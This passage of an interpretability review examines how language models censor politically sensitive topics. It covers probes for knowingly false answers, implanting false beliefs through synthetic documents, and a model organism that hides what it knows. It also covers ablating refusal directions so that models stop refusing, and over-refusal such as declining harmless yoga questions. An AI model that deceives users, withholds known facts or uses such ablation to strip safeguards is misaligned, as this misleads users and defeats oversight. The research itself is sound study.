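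These figures come from an easy version of the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how deceptive it was, and the test used only answers rated above 90 or below 10. This left out 81% to 92% of each model's answers, including most of the mixed and evasive ones that make censorship hard to recognise. The 0.98 is therefore weak evidence of how the probes would rank a typical answer.

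The honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model. If a model answers questions about one topic honestly and questions about another falsely, a probe can get a high score by telling the topics apart. Comparing true and false answers to the same question would prevent this. Hollinsworth and colleagues print only one such pair, in which Qwen3.5-397B explains why Hong Kong's 2019 district elections mattered. The axial probe correctly scored the deceptive answer higher (−4.8) than the truthful one (−15.9).

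Even a perfect separation would not show that the models were lying. The rater saw only the question and the answer, and compared the answer with independent reporting, so an answer that presents the government's position as the only valid view counts as deceptive whether or not the model believes it. The team's definition of a knowing falsehood requires evidence of belief, such as the model giving the true answer once the pressure to censor is gone. The test did not include this check for each answer.

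The result is still informative because the probes were trained on many other kinds of falsehoods and not on political answers. Such a probe would be unlikely to score the official account as false unless the model represented it similarly to other falsehoods. If a model had fully learned the official account as fact, we would expect the probe to score it like a true statement.

### Withheld, or taught something false?

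That expectation has some experimental support. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama-3.3-70B believe 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. They trained it on tens of thousands of invented articles and other documents that presented a claim as true. The model then often used the claim in related tasks and defended it when another model argued against it. Linear probes often failed to separate these claims from things the model knew. When the researchers only put a claim in the prompt, the model repeated it but often gave it up under pressure, and its activations for the claim still differed from those for things it knew.

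The false answers of the censored models look more like the prompted claims. The models often answer truthfully when the prompt changes, and they can often recognise their false answers as false when judging them. This supports "knows but withholds" for many of the facts, but not all. After honesty training, the smaller Qwen3 model still contradicted 20% of the facts more often than it stated them. It may never have learned these facts, or its training may have replaced them with false claims. Slocum and colleagues found plausible claims much easier to implant than absurd ones such as a new law of gravity, so training might well implant a false account of an obscure incident in Hong Kong.

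A model may also have learned both accounts from different sources without treating either as its own belief, in which case the context would decide which one it gives. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) measured whether an 8-billion-parameter model preferred true or false statements on 31 censored facts, in contexts that ranged from neutral to provocative. In a neutral example, the model preferred the true statement that the government sent troops against civilian protesters at Tiananmen, by a margin of 18.0. In a provocative example, it preferred a false statement to the true one that China censors discussion of the massacre, by 17.6. The two examples concern different facts, so the wording may not explain the reversal, but they show that a model can prefer the truth about one part of an event and a falsehood about another.

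Researchers can show more convincingly that a model knows something by getting it to use the information. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) did this with a model organism that denies knowing its user's gender. On questions whose correct answer depended on gender, it did about as well as the original model did when the prompt stated the gender. Without that information, the original model scored near chance. A similar test for censorship would be a task that requires a withheld fact but doesn't ask for it, such as putting events in order or finding an error in a timeline. If a model used the true date there but denied the event elsewhere, that would be strong evidence that it was withholding what it knew.

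### Reading an answer that the model refuses to give

A refusal contains no claim that could be true or false, so a probe has to target the missing answer. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) tested this on questions with numerical answers, such as the average IQ in a country or the rate of drug abuse in an occupation. Two Gemma models and Yi-6B-Chat often refused such questions. The researchers got them to answer anyway and used the numbers as labels, whether or not they were accurate. They took the activations from the harmless prompt "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation.

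Ridge probes could predict many of the refused answers. For national IQ, the correlation between prediction and answer was above 0.8. For occupations in the larger Gemma model, most correlations were around 0.7 and some exceeded 0.9. Probes did much worse on political figures and invented names. In some cases, a probe trained on a model before refusal training worked about as well on the model after it. Refusal training therefore seems to leave much of this information in place.

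But the activation may not contain the number the probe predicts. For example, if a model represents how rich a country is, a probe could use that to predict many other statistics correlated with wealth. The model might compute its own answer from the same associations only when asked.

Shrivastava and Holtzman also asked the models to compare pairs, such as which of two countries has more income inequality, and turned the choices into rankings. For two attributes of occupations, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation above 0.7 with these rankings. The correlations are not enough to support their conclusion that the models actively use the information, because they did not test whether changing the activations changes the choices. A model that gives a country a high number will usually also pick it in a comparison, so a probe that predicts the numbers should predict the choices too,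 even if neither the numbers nor the choices depend on the probe's direction.

### A truth signal next to a false answer

If a model represents a statement as false and outputs it anyway, that representation alone does not determine the output. The evidence so far fits two explanations. The simpler one is that the representation is present while the model generates the statement, but something connected with the sensitive topic overrides it. The other is that it forms only after the words are written, too late to influence them. The FIBS probes read the activations after the answer is complete and a new question about its truthfulness has been added. The probe from the 306 pairs reads the answer itself. In both cases the model has already processed words it has written, and it may represent them as false in the same way that it represents a false statement by someone else.

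Researchers could separate these explanations by training a probe on the last token of the question to predict whether the answer will be true. They could also insert a false answer written by another model. If a probe scores it the same as the model's own false answer, the signal reflects the text rather than a decision to withhold.

Steering offers some evidence that this direction affects the output. Casademunt and colleagues computed the difference of means from the same 306 pairs and added it to the activations as the models answered. In Qwen3-32B, the share of facts the model contradicted fell from 22.2% to 9.9%, and the share it stated rose from 68.8% to 84.9%. A system prompt asking for honesty had a smaller effect, and the model still contradicted 19.6% of facts and stated 76.1%. In the smaller model, steering reduced contradicted facts only from 43.8% to 37.0%. Adding random noise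 had little effect in preliminary tests, though steering along an unrelated direction would have been a better control.

The steering direction came from statements about subjects like the blue whale, so it could not have supplied facts about Tiananmen or Falun Gong. It must have made the larger model more likely to state facts it already had. It may have acted like an instruction to be accurate, without changing how the model represented the truth of any particular statement.

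## If models detect a censored topic equally well, why do they answer differently?

Qwen3-32B often gives a false account of an event, although it can also give the true one. Some other models tell the truth about similar events, and some refuse to answer. Frank argues that these models differ little in what they detect and more in routing, the learned step from a detected topic to a way of responding. Developers install routing in post-training, when a model that can already predict text learns to behave as an assistant, so it can differ between models from different developers.

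Frank infers the routing step from interventions instead of observing it, so this conclusion could be wrong. The replies may differ for another reason, such as missing knowledge. The intervention may also change something other than routing, or the models may not detect the topic equally well.

### Sixteen questions in Chinese

The main comparison uses questions in Chinese on eight censored topics, each worded once as an accusation and once as a provocation. Human raters labelled 128 answers from four models. They could give an answer more than one label, so the rows can add up to more than 100%. The paper calls slanted answers "propaganda".

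| Model | Accurate | Slanted | Evasive | Refused | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

Each model's percentages are based on 32 answers to only 16 questions. Half of the answers seem to come from a second run, in which Frank ablated a direction unrelated to politics. The paper reports 29 slanted answers out of 64 both with and without that ablation, which together match the 58 slanted answers in the table. Even with 16 questions, the difference between Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B is much too large to be due to chance.

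The slant is also specific to China. Google's Gemini scored answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure official line). Every model averaged about 1 on matched questions about other countries, such as one on the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio.

Some of the other differences may have little to do with routing. DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini are small models that often got facts wrong, so their inaccurate answers may reflect missing knowledge. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model meant as a Western comparison, evaded more than half of the questions. That could be due to general caution about provocative wording rather than Chinese censorship.

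The number of refusals depends on the counting method. The human raters found four among the 128 answers, all from GLM-4-9B. The paper's automatic count, apparently for the same 16 questions, gives nine or ten across the four models, including three or four from Phi-4-mini, where the raters found none.

### The same question in another language

If a model answers a question in English but refuses it in Chinese, it probably has the knowledge, and something about the language changes the response. Frank's best example is GLM-Z1-9B, a reasoning model from Zhipu. It gave detailed answers to all 32 English questions, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

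The two languages are harder to compare for models that also refused in English, because half of the English questions were neutral or only mildly pointed, while all the Chinese ones were accusatory or provocative. Qwen3-8B refused four questions in each language, which is 12.5% of the English questions and 25% of the Chinese ones. If all four English refusals were in the harsher half, the rate for comparable questions would be 25% in both languages.

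A much larger audit found that models gave slanted responses more often when asked in Chinese than in English. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, collected 21,708 responses from nine models that accept images, seven of them Chinese. They asked the models to describe sensitive photographs or introduce their subjects. Two language models judged whether each response was slanted, meaning that it advanced the Chinese government's account. On a sample of 200, their labels agreed with the majority of three human experts 89.2% of the time. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of a slanted response, so a model that slants 10% of its English responses would slant about 25% of its Chinese ones.

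This supports Frank's observation but complicates the explanation. The increase was about the same for the Chinese models as for the two non-Chinese models, from Mistral and Meta, whose developers presumably did not train them to follow the Communist Party's line. A simpler explanation is that Chinese-language text contains more of the official account, so any model trained on it will repeat more of that account when writing in Chinese. Chinese models still slanted their answers 1.6 or 3.2 times as often overall, depending on the judge, so their developers' choices may add to an effect that can occur without special routing.

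### From refusals to slanted answers

Frank also compared successive models from Alibaba on the 16 Chinese questions:

| Model | Released | Refusals | Slant score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Frank concludes that slanted answers have replaced refusals as the main form of control. But Qwen2.5-7B already slanted nearly all its answers and hardly refused, so refusals rose before they fell, and the fall amounts to four questions. Refusals also rose and then fell in a 24-question screen in Frank's follow-up, from 4% to 33% to 0%. The slant scores come from Gemini alone, which tends to label answers as politically framed where human raters label them incomplete, and no human rater checked the perfect 5.00 score. Gemini also tagged two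 of Qwen3.5-9B's replies as resembling refusals.

The audit of image models is better evidence for the trend. Yang and colleagues found that slanted responses became more common and explicit refusals rarer across four generations of Qwen models. The generations also differ in size, and the newest has a different architecture, so this doesn't show that Alibaba deliberately replaced refusals with slanted responses. It does confirm that a model can score as less censored on a test that counts only refusals while its answers move closer to the official line.

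The same problem affects Yi-1.5-9B, Frank's example of a model that detects political topics without routing them. Yi almost never refused, but Qwen3.5 refused even less and still slanted its answers.

Refusal counts also miss deflections, such as directing the user to official channels. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition. They kept each request the same except for the names of the cities and the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign country and 28.5% of those set in a fictional place. The same four models deflected 2% of political requests in English and 23% in Chinese.

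However, the gap in refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad was about 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English, so asking in Chinese did not simply increase censorship. Counting deflections as refusals did not remove the difference. The coding of the Chinese answers was still preliminary, while the method for coding the English answers had closely matched human coders.

The same audit found a behavioural parallel to Frank's claim that models detect more than their replies show. Research on Chinese censorship has found that it targets attempts to organise people more than criticism of the government. Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify requests by whether they involved organising others. The three models that completed the task correctly labelled 95.2% of the requests that only expressed political views. Yet the four Chinese models refused 42% of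 the anti-government requests that only expressed views.

So the broad refusals don't seem to happen because the model can't tell criticism from organising. But a model that can make a distinction when asked may not make it while deciding whether to help. Also, the classification was in Chinese, while the 42% comes from English requests.

### Removing a direction, or reversing it

Behaviour alone can't separate detection from routing, so Frank's causal argument depends on the ablations. These used the difference of means between sensitive and harmless prompts, scaled to a direction v of length 1, and the formula

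h′ = h − α(h · v)v

The component of the new activation along v is then

h′ · v = (1 − α)(h · v)

So α = 1 removes the component, α = 2 reverses its sign, and α = 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. The strengths behind the main results are:

| Result | Strength α | Component after the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B stops refusing Tiananmen questions | 8 | −7 times the original |
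| Qwen3-8B gives wrong events and dates | 2 to 20 | −1 to −19 times |
| Repeat with separate prompts for choosing α | 2, 5 or 8, depending on the layer | −1, −4 or −7 times |
| Comparison across several models | Not stated | Unknown |
| Direction built from eight topics | Not stated | Unknown |
| Unrelated directions | Not stated | Unknown |

None of these results is known to use α = 1, so none shows that the models need the direction to censor. Suppose a model adds two copies of the sensitivity signal and refuses if the total is above zero. A sensitive question gives each copy the value 1. Removing one copy (α = 1) leaves a total of 0 + 1 = 1, so the model still refuses. Ablating that copy with α = 8 gives −7 + 1 = −6, so the model answers. A strong ablation can therefore stop a refusal even when the model doesn't need the ablated copy to refuse.

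Qwen3-8B may be a model of this kind. Frank reports that most refusals persisted at α = 2. If weaker ablations have weaker effects, even more would have persisted at α = 1, which suggests that removing the direction at one layer would leave most of the censorship in place. The result at α = 8 still shows that the output responds to the direction, but it is closer to steering evidence than to a test of whether the direction is necessary. In the follow-up, Frank calls a similar operation with α = 5 a "directional intervention" because it is not an exact projection.

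The repeat experiment can't show whether the ablation eliminates refusals, because the model refused none of the ten test prompts before the ablation. Frank ran it because four of the eight Tiananmen prompts had served both to choose α and to measure the effect. The new version used two prompts to choose α, and two others plus eight from a broader set to measure the effect. At two of the six layers, the model refused one of those ten prompts after the ablation.

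The eight-topic direction reduced refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%, a difference of roughly four of 72 prompts. Frank attributes this to averaging over many topics, which dilutes the effect on each. In the follow-up, three automated judges counted nine refusals by Qwen3-8B across 120 prompts on 15 topics, and eight of the nine were on Tiananmen. Nine is probably an undercount, because two human raters marked 22 and 44 replies as refusals in another run of 120 prompts. But if the model consistently refuses only Tiananmen questions, a direction for political sensitivity in general mostly describes topics that it answers, which may be why the dilution is so strong. The refusals may depend on something much closer to "Tiananmen" than to the general concept that a probe can detect across topics.

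### Did ablation restore the truth?

For the comparison across models, human raters read 32 answers without ablation, 32 with the political direction ablated and 32 with the safety direction ablated. The safety direction is the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Answer | No ablation | Political direction | Safety direction |
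|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly accurate | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Confabulated | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The rise in accurate answers from 46.9% to 53.1% could easily be due to chance, so it hardly supports Frank's claim that ablation removed censorship in GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini. If we include partly accurate answers, the total rose from 20 to 24 with the political ablation and to 25 with the safety ablation, so any small improvement may not be specific to politics.

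No answer in this comparison named the wrong event, but that was already true without ablation. The result therefore shows that ablation did little damage, not that it uncovered withheld knowledge. There was also little censorship for ablation to remove. GLM-4-9B answered most questions accurately even in Chinese, and elsewhere in the paper Frank treats GLM-4 and Phi-4 as models without political routing.

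As a control, unrelated directions (sentiment, formality and a random direction) were ablated in five models. Qwen3-8B refused 17 prompts before ablation, and ablating any of these directions changed that number by at most two. The control is less informative for the other four models because they refused so few prompts to begin with. DeepSeek-R1-7B, for example, refused two of 48, and ablating an unrelated direction changed that number by as many as two. The paper states that ablating the political direction eliminated refusals in every model, which is inconsistent with the 18.4% that remained in Qwen3-8B when the eight-topic direction was ablated.

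Qwen3-8B was the exception to the pattern of little damage. Frank counts 72% of its 96 replies as confabulated and describes these as wrong events or wrong dates, but those two categories cover only 59% of replies. The rest of the 72% are generic replies that no longer address the topic. Another 19% were garbled, so about nine in ten replies were badly damaged.

Frank infers that Qwen3-8B stores facts about Tiananmen along the same direction as the cue to censor. This assumes that the strength of the ablation didn't cause the damage. But the other models may have received a milder ablation, and ablating the safety direction, which produced no wrong events in Qwen3-8B, is an imperfect control for strength. Ablation moves the activation by α times its component along the ablated direction. If that component is 10 for the political direction and 2 for the safety direction, α = 8 moves the activation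 by 80 along the first and 16 along the second.

The follow-up gives another reason to doubt that the facts and the cue are inseparable. Frank subtracted a fixed multiple of the sensitive-minus-control difference from Qwen3-8B's activations instead of scaling each activation's own component. As the multiple grew, replies to Tiananmen questions went from refusals to evasions to factual answers. Automated judges assigned these labels, and only the distinction between refusals and other replies was checked against human ratings. But if the labels are roughly right, Qwen3-8B can stop refusing and still describe the right event, and the Pearl Harbor answers came at least partly from the scaling method.

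### Why a direction fails in another model

Frank also tried Qwen3-8B's political direction in GLM-4-9B, whose activation vectors have the same number of dimensions. Refusals fell from five of 48 to four, and the transferred direction had a cosine similarity of 0.004 with GLM's own political direction. Frank concludes that the two models learned independent representations of political sensitivity.

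We would expect a cosine near zero even if the two models' representations were equivalent. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and one model stored sensitivity in the first while the other stored it in the second. Their directions would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0, although swapping the two numbers in one model would make the directions identical. Nothing in training gives the 4,096 numbers the same order or meaning in two separately trained models. Two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so 0.004 is consistent with chance.

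A fair test has to align the two models' activation spaces before comparing directions. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that a rotation could align two models' spaces well enough for a refusal direction from one to work in the other, even when their architectures differed. The failed transfer from Qwen to GLM therefore shows that developers can't copy a direction between models without aligning them first, but it doesn't show that the models represent the topic differently.

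Comparing two directions inside the same model avoids the problem, because rotating the whole space leaves the angle between them unchanged. Frank found that the political and safety directions were close to perpendicular in Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B, Phi-4-mini and Yi. In GLM-4-9B they nearly coincided in the early layers, with a cosine of 0.93, and separated later. This may not reflect a difference between developers, because the choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of model. When Frank built the political direction from a broader set of prompts, the cosine at layer 6 fell to 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.30.

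The measured cosine also depends on the number of prompts. In Yi, the cosine between the political and safety directions was 0.83 with eight pairs of harmful and harmless requests, but at most 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank now recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons, although the political directions came from 24.

Small samples were just as misleading for behaviour. Frank screened 46 models to see how much more often they censored questions about China than matched questions about other countries. With eight questions, the gap was 88 percentage points for Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and −50 for Baidu's ERNIE, which seemed to censor questions about other countries more. With 32 questions, Kimi-K2's gap fell to 9 points and ERNIE's rose to 74. In this larger screen, only four of the 38 models with usable data had a gap above 20 points, including Amazon's Nova.

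### Was detection equal?

The case for routing depends on detection being the same in models that answer differently. Frank's evidence for this is probe accuracy, which can't go above 100% and doesn't measure how strong the signal is. Suppose two models both refuse when their sensitivity signal is above 1. In one, sensitive questions have a signal of 3 and harmless ones −3. In the other, the values are 0.5 and −0.5. A probe classifies every question correctly in both models, but only the first refuses the sensitive ones. The models answer differently because their detection signals differ in strength, even though their routing rule is the same.

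There is some evidence of such differences. Frank resampled the 48 prompts 1,000 times, recomputed the political direction each time and compared it with the original. The cosine similarity was above 0.95 in both Qwen3.5 models and in Qwen3-8B from layer 12 onwards, but only 0.58 to 0.83 in Phi-4 and 0.55 to 0.80 in GLM-4. The direction was therefore more stable in the models that censored most than in two that censored little.

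Frank takes this as support for routing, arguing that post-training gives the direction a clearer structure where it installs a policy. But the same numbers could also arise if the censoring models represent political sensitivity more strongly or more consistently in the first place. Frank rejects an explanation based on the scale of the signal because all the models reached 100% accuracy on the training prompts, but probes reach that score even with random labels.

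Detection may also depend on the question's language. The original paper claims that it doesn't, but reports no probe results for the Chinese prompts. In a preliminary test of 16 prompt pairs for the follow-up, Frank found that Chinese questions about Tiananmen and Xi Jinping produced higher activation than their English versions at the layer where routing seems to begin. Harmless topics showed no such difference. A stronger signal could lead to more censorship in Chinese even if the routing rule were the same in both languages.

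The latest version of the follow-up makes a narrower claim about what the models share. A linear probe can read the topic in each of the four models, with 93.8% to 99.0% accuracy on held-out topics, but the models need not share a direction, a geometry or a code. This claim is easier to defend, and it leaves open how much of the difference in the models' answers comes from how they detect the topic.

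Comparing topics within one model avoids some of these difficulties. According to the automated judges, Qwen3-8B refused all eight questions about Tiananmen, answered all eight about Hong Kong factually and gave slanted answers to four of the eight about Tibet. A probe trained on other topics can classify all three as sensitive, so detecting general sensitivity is not enough to determine the response. The model must also be using something more specific, which could be the identity of the topic, the strength of the signal or a policy learned for that topic. The evidence so far comes only from finished models, so it doesn't show whether post-training created such a policy. Frank could test this by comparing a model before and after post-training.

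## Which parts of the model turn a detected topic into a refusal?

To find the parts of a model that turn a detected topic into a refusal, researchers have to measure the detected concept and the response separately, then look for what connects them. Most of this work concerns harmful requests, such as asking for help with a crime, because models refuse these more consistently than they refuse questions about censored topics.

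### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and each template token after the user's message. They kept the direction that best controlled refusals on separate examples. Ablating this refusal direction at every layer and token stopped most refusals of harmful requests. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

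This ablation is better evidence that the models need the direction to refuse than Frank's censorship study is, because it removes the direction exactly, whereas the known strengths in that study reverse it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the experiment and found a smaller effect, with refusals of harmful requests falling from 68% to 20%. There may also be more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

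What the direction represents is less clear. The model refused the harmful instructions but not the harmless ones, so the difference of means could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger". The yoga reply fits that reading because Gemma said yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", but a model trained to give reasons for refusing might invent one for any refusal.

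### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template tokens that end the user's turn. Activations for accepted harmful instructions resembled those for other harmful instructions at the end of the instruction, but resembled those for other accepted instructions at the end of the prompt. The last token of the instruction therefore seems to encode harmfulness, while the last token of the prompt seems to encode whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

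Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can cause a refusal, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two should have different effects. They asked the model whether a request, such as how to make a cake, could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They concluded that only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of whether a request is harmful.

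In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may simply promote words associated with refusal. If so, the test can't show that the direction leaves the model's judgement of harmfulness unchanged, because promoting "No" could hide a change in that judgement.

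The evidence for the harmfulness direction is also uneven. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of such answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a repeat that matched the steering strength to that of a random direction.

If harmfulness is present at the end of the instruction and refusal appears a few tokens later, attention has to carry information between those positions, because feedforward layers process each token separately.

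### What a single attention head contributes

Each attention step has several attention heads, which work in parallel and can each draw on different earlier tokens. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads. In the follow-up to the censorship study, Frank used 120 pairs of questions on 15 political topics to look for the heads involved in routing. In one pair, the first question is about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the second is about what happened at the Berlin Wall the same year.

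The simplest method is direct logit attribution. Because each logit is a weighted sum of what the model's components have added to the residual stream, we can split a difference between logits into one contribution per component:

logit(refuse) − logit(answer) = d · x₁ + d · x₂ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the vectors that the components added at the last token of the prompt. The vector d is the average of the output weights for a set of refusal words, minus the output weights for the first meaningful word of the answer to the control question. A model rescales its final activation before computing logits, and Frank holds that scale fixed so that the components' contributions still sum to the total. A head's score is its contribution on the sensitive question minus its contribution on the control.

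Direct attribution misses indirect effects. Suppose attention head A adds 0.01 to the refusal score but also writes a signal that causes a later head, B, to add 2. Direct attribution assigns 0.01 to A and 2 to B, although removing A would eliminate both contributions.

### Four methods, four rankings

Frank therefore used three more methods, each of which intervenes on individual heads. L17.H17 means head 17 in layer 17.

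| Method | Question | Leading head in Qwen3-8B | Result for L17.H17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | Which heads push directly towards refusal words? | L35.H25 | 149th of 1,152 |
| Directional intervention | Which heads matter when their political signal is reversed? | L22.H7 | 6th |
| Interchange | Which heads matter when their activity is swapped between questions? | L17.H17 | 1st of 10 tested |
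| Knockout | Does removing the head weaken later ones? | Only L17.H17 tested as the gate | 5 of 6 later heads weakened |

With 120 pairs instead of the original 24, L17.H17 fell to 292nd in direct attribution and contributes less than 1% of the direct output signal. Frank nevertheless calls it a gate, an early component that helps start the refusal, and calls the later heads amplifiers.

The directional intervention and the interchange both measure how probable the model finds the answer to the control question. Let ℓ be the average negative log probability per token of that answer, so a higher ℓ means a less likely answer. The baseline gap is

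G = ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(control)

If the Berlin Wall answer has ℓ = 1 after the Berlin Wall question and ℓ = 3 after the Tiananmen question, the gap is 2. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the head's activity on the sensitive question is replaced with its activity on the control question. Sufficiency is the share that appears when the head's activity on the control question is replaced with its activity on the sensitive question.

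For L17.H17, necessity was 1.13% and sufficiency 0.34%. In our example, the first swap would lower ℓ from 3 to about 2.977, and the second would raise it from 1 to about 1.007. These effects are tiny but unlikely to be due to chance, because none of 10,000 randomised versions of the data produced a combined effect as large. But Frank ran the interchange on only ten heads, so a stronger gate could exist among the other 1,142.

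A more serious problem is that the gap does not measure refusal. An answer about the Berlin Wall is unlikely after a question about Tiananmen, whether or not the model refuses, because it is about the wrong event. Qwen3-8B also answers most of the 120 political questions. A head that only carried information about which event was in the question to later layers could therefore pass both interchange tests. Frank reports that on sensitive questions L17.H17 attends to the relevant word, such as the name of the event, which is as consistent with this explanation as with a censorship gate.

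The knockout avoids much of this problem because it measures the later heads' direct push towards refusal words. Removing L17.H17 reduced this push in five of six later heads. The largest drop was 0.028 in L22.H7, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 0.037. The push from the sixth head rose by 0.018, which offset almost a third of the combined drop in the other five. In a smaller check with 20 pairs, knocking out the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. The largest drop from a random head was 7.7%, only slightly smaller than the gate's.

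Even then, the path to the output is incomplete. Each amplifier that Frank tested also contributes less than 1% of the direct output signal. The knockout results don't show that the heads with the largest direct contributions, such as L35.H25, depend on the gate.

### The same test in Phi and Gemma

Frank applied the four methods to Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B as well:

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
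|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

In Phi and Gemma, the gate ranked first in both the directional intervention and the interchange, so identifying it depends less on the method than in Qwen. In all three models, though, removing the gate clearly strengthened one of the later heads. In Phi this was L16.H13, which Frank elsewhere calls the top amplifier. An amplifier that contributes more to refusal without the gate can't simply be passing on the gate's signal. It may be compensating for the loss, as other attention layers do in the self-repair experiments.

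### Internal effects and actual refusals

These measurements all cover either quantities inside the model or probabilities of a fixed piece of text. To find out whether the circuit controls what the model writes, Frank intervened on groups of heads in Phi-4-mini while it replied to harmful requests. Human raters labelled 33 replies per condition without knowing which intervention had produced each one.

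| Heads affected in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate, L13.H7 | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| An older group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Acting on the gate alone changed one refusal, which could easily be chance. The 95% interval includes reductions of up to 15 percentage points, so a modest effect is possible, but Phi clearly does not need the gate to refuse. Acting on ten heads across layers removed most refusals. The two conditions were not tested on exactly the same prompts, but on the 15 prompts they shared, 11 replies changed from refusal to non-refusal and none changed the other way.

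This is the study's strongest evidence that attention heads control refusals, but it has two gaps. The study did not test ten random heads for comparison, so some of the effect could come from disturbing that many heads at once. The raters also judged only whether a reply was a refusal, so a garbled reply would count as a success for the intervention. The group of 26 heads had a smaller effect than the group of ten, so the number of heads alone does not determine the result. The larger group may have included heads that normally work against refusal.

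The gate's necessity was higher in Gemma than in the other two models, but intervening on whole bands of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, according to an automated count. Frank did not test whether removing the gate changes refusals in Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models whose circuit concerns political censorship.

A larger internal change doesn't reliably identify the prompts whose replies will change. Frank compared 96 of Phi's replies with the change in its activations along a detection direction. The correlation between this change and refusal was 0.43 across all five interventions, but −0.09 (interval −0.38 to 0.22) among replies produced by the same intervention. The change in activations could therefore be used to tell strong interventions from weak ones, but there was no sign that it predicted which requests the model would stop refusing. The second correlation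 is imprecise because three of the interventions left almost every refusal in place.

In a separate experiment, Frank found that encoding the prompts greatly weakened the gates' effect and mostly prevented refusals, as we would expect if a model has to detect a topic before routing it.

### What the feedforward layers do

Attention can move the signal to the end of the prompt, but other components may turn it into refusal words. In Qwen3-8B, feedforward layers supplied about 23% of the direct attribution across the 15 topics and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. In another interchange test, the strongest feedforward layers had a larger effect than the gate. Frank did not trace which features in those layers were responsible.

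Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared the two kinds of layer in 18 pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after post-training. They applied the model's output stage to the activation at each layer and computed a refusal score:

R(h) = log Σ exp(z_refuse) − log Σ exp(z_comply)

The sums are over the logits z of words typical of refusing and of complying. A layer's "refusal writing" is the change in R when the layer adds its output. A layer writes refusal selectively if it raises R more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

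Early attention layers made harmfulness easier for a probe to read, while late feedforward layers wrote most of the selective refusal signal. Post-training increased the refusal signal written by the feedforward layers in all 18 pairs, but it did not systematically make harmfulness easier to read. This supports the idea that developers mostly train the response rather than the detection. A similar before-and-after comparison is missing for political censorship. The evidence is weakened because most of the comparisons read the two versions of a model at different positions in differently formatted prompts. When Weng and colleagues used the same input and position for six of the pairs, the increase in refusal signal remained.

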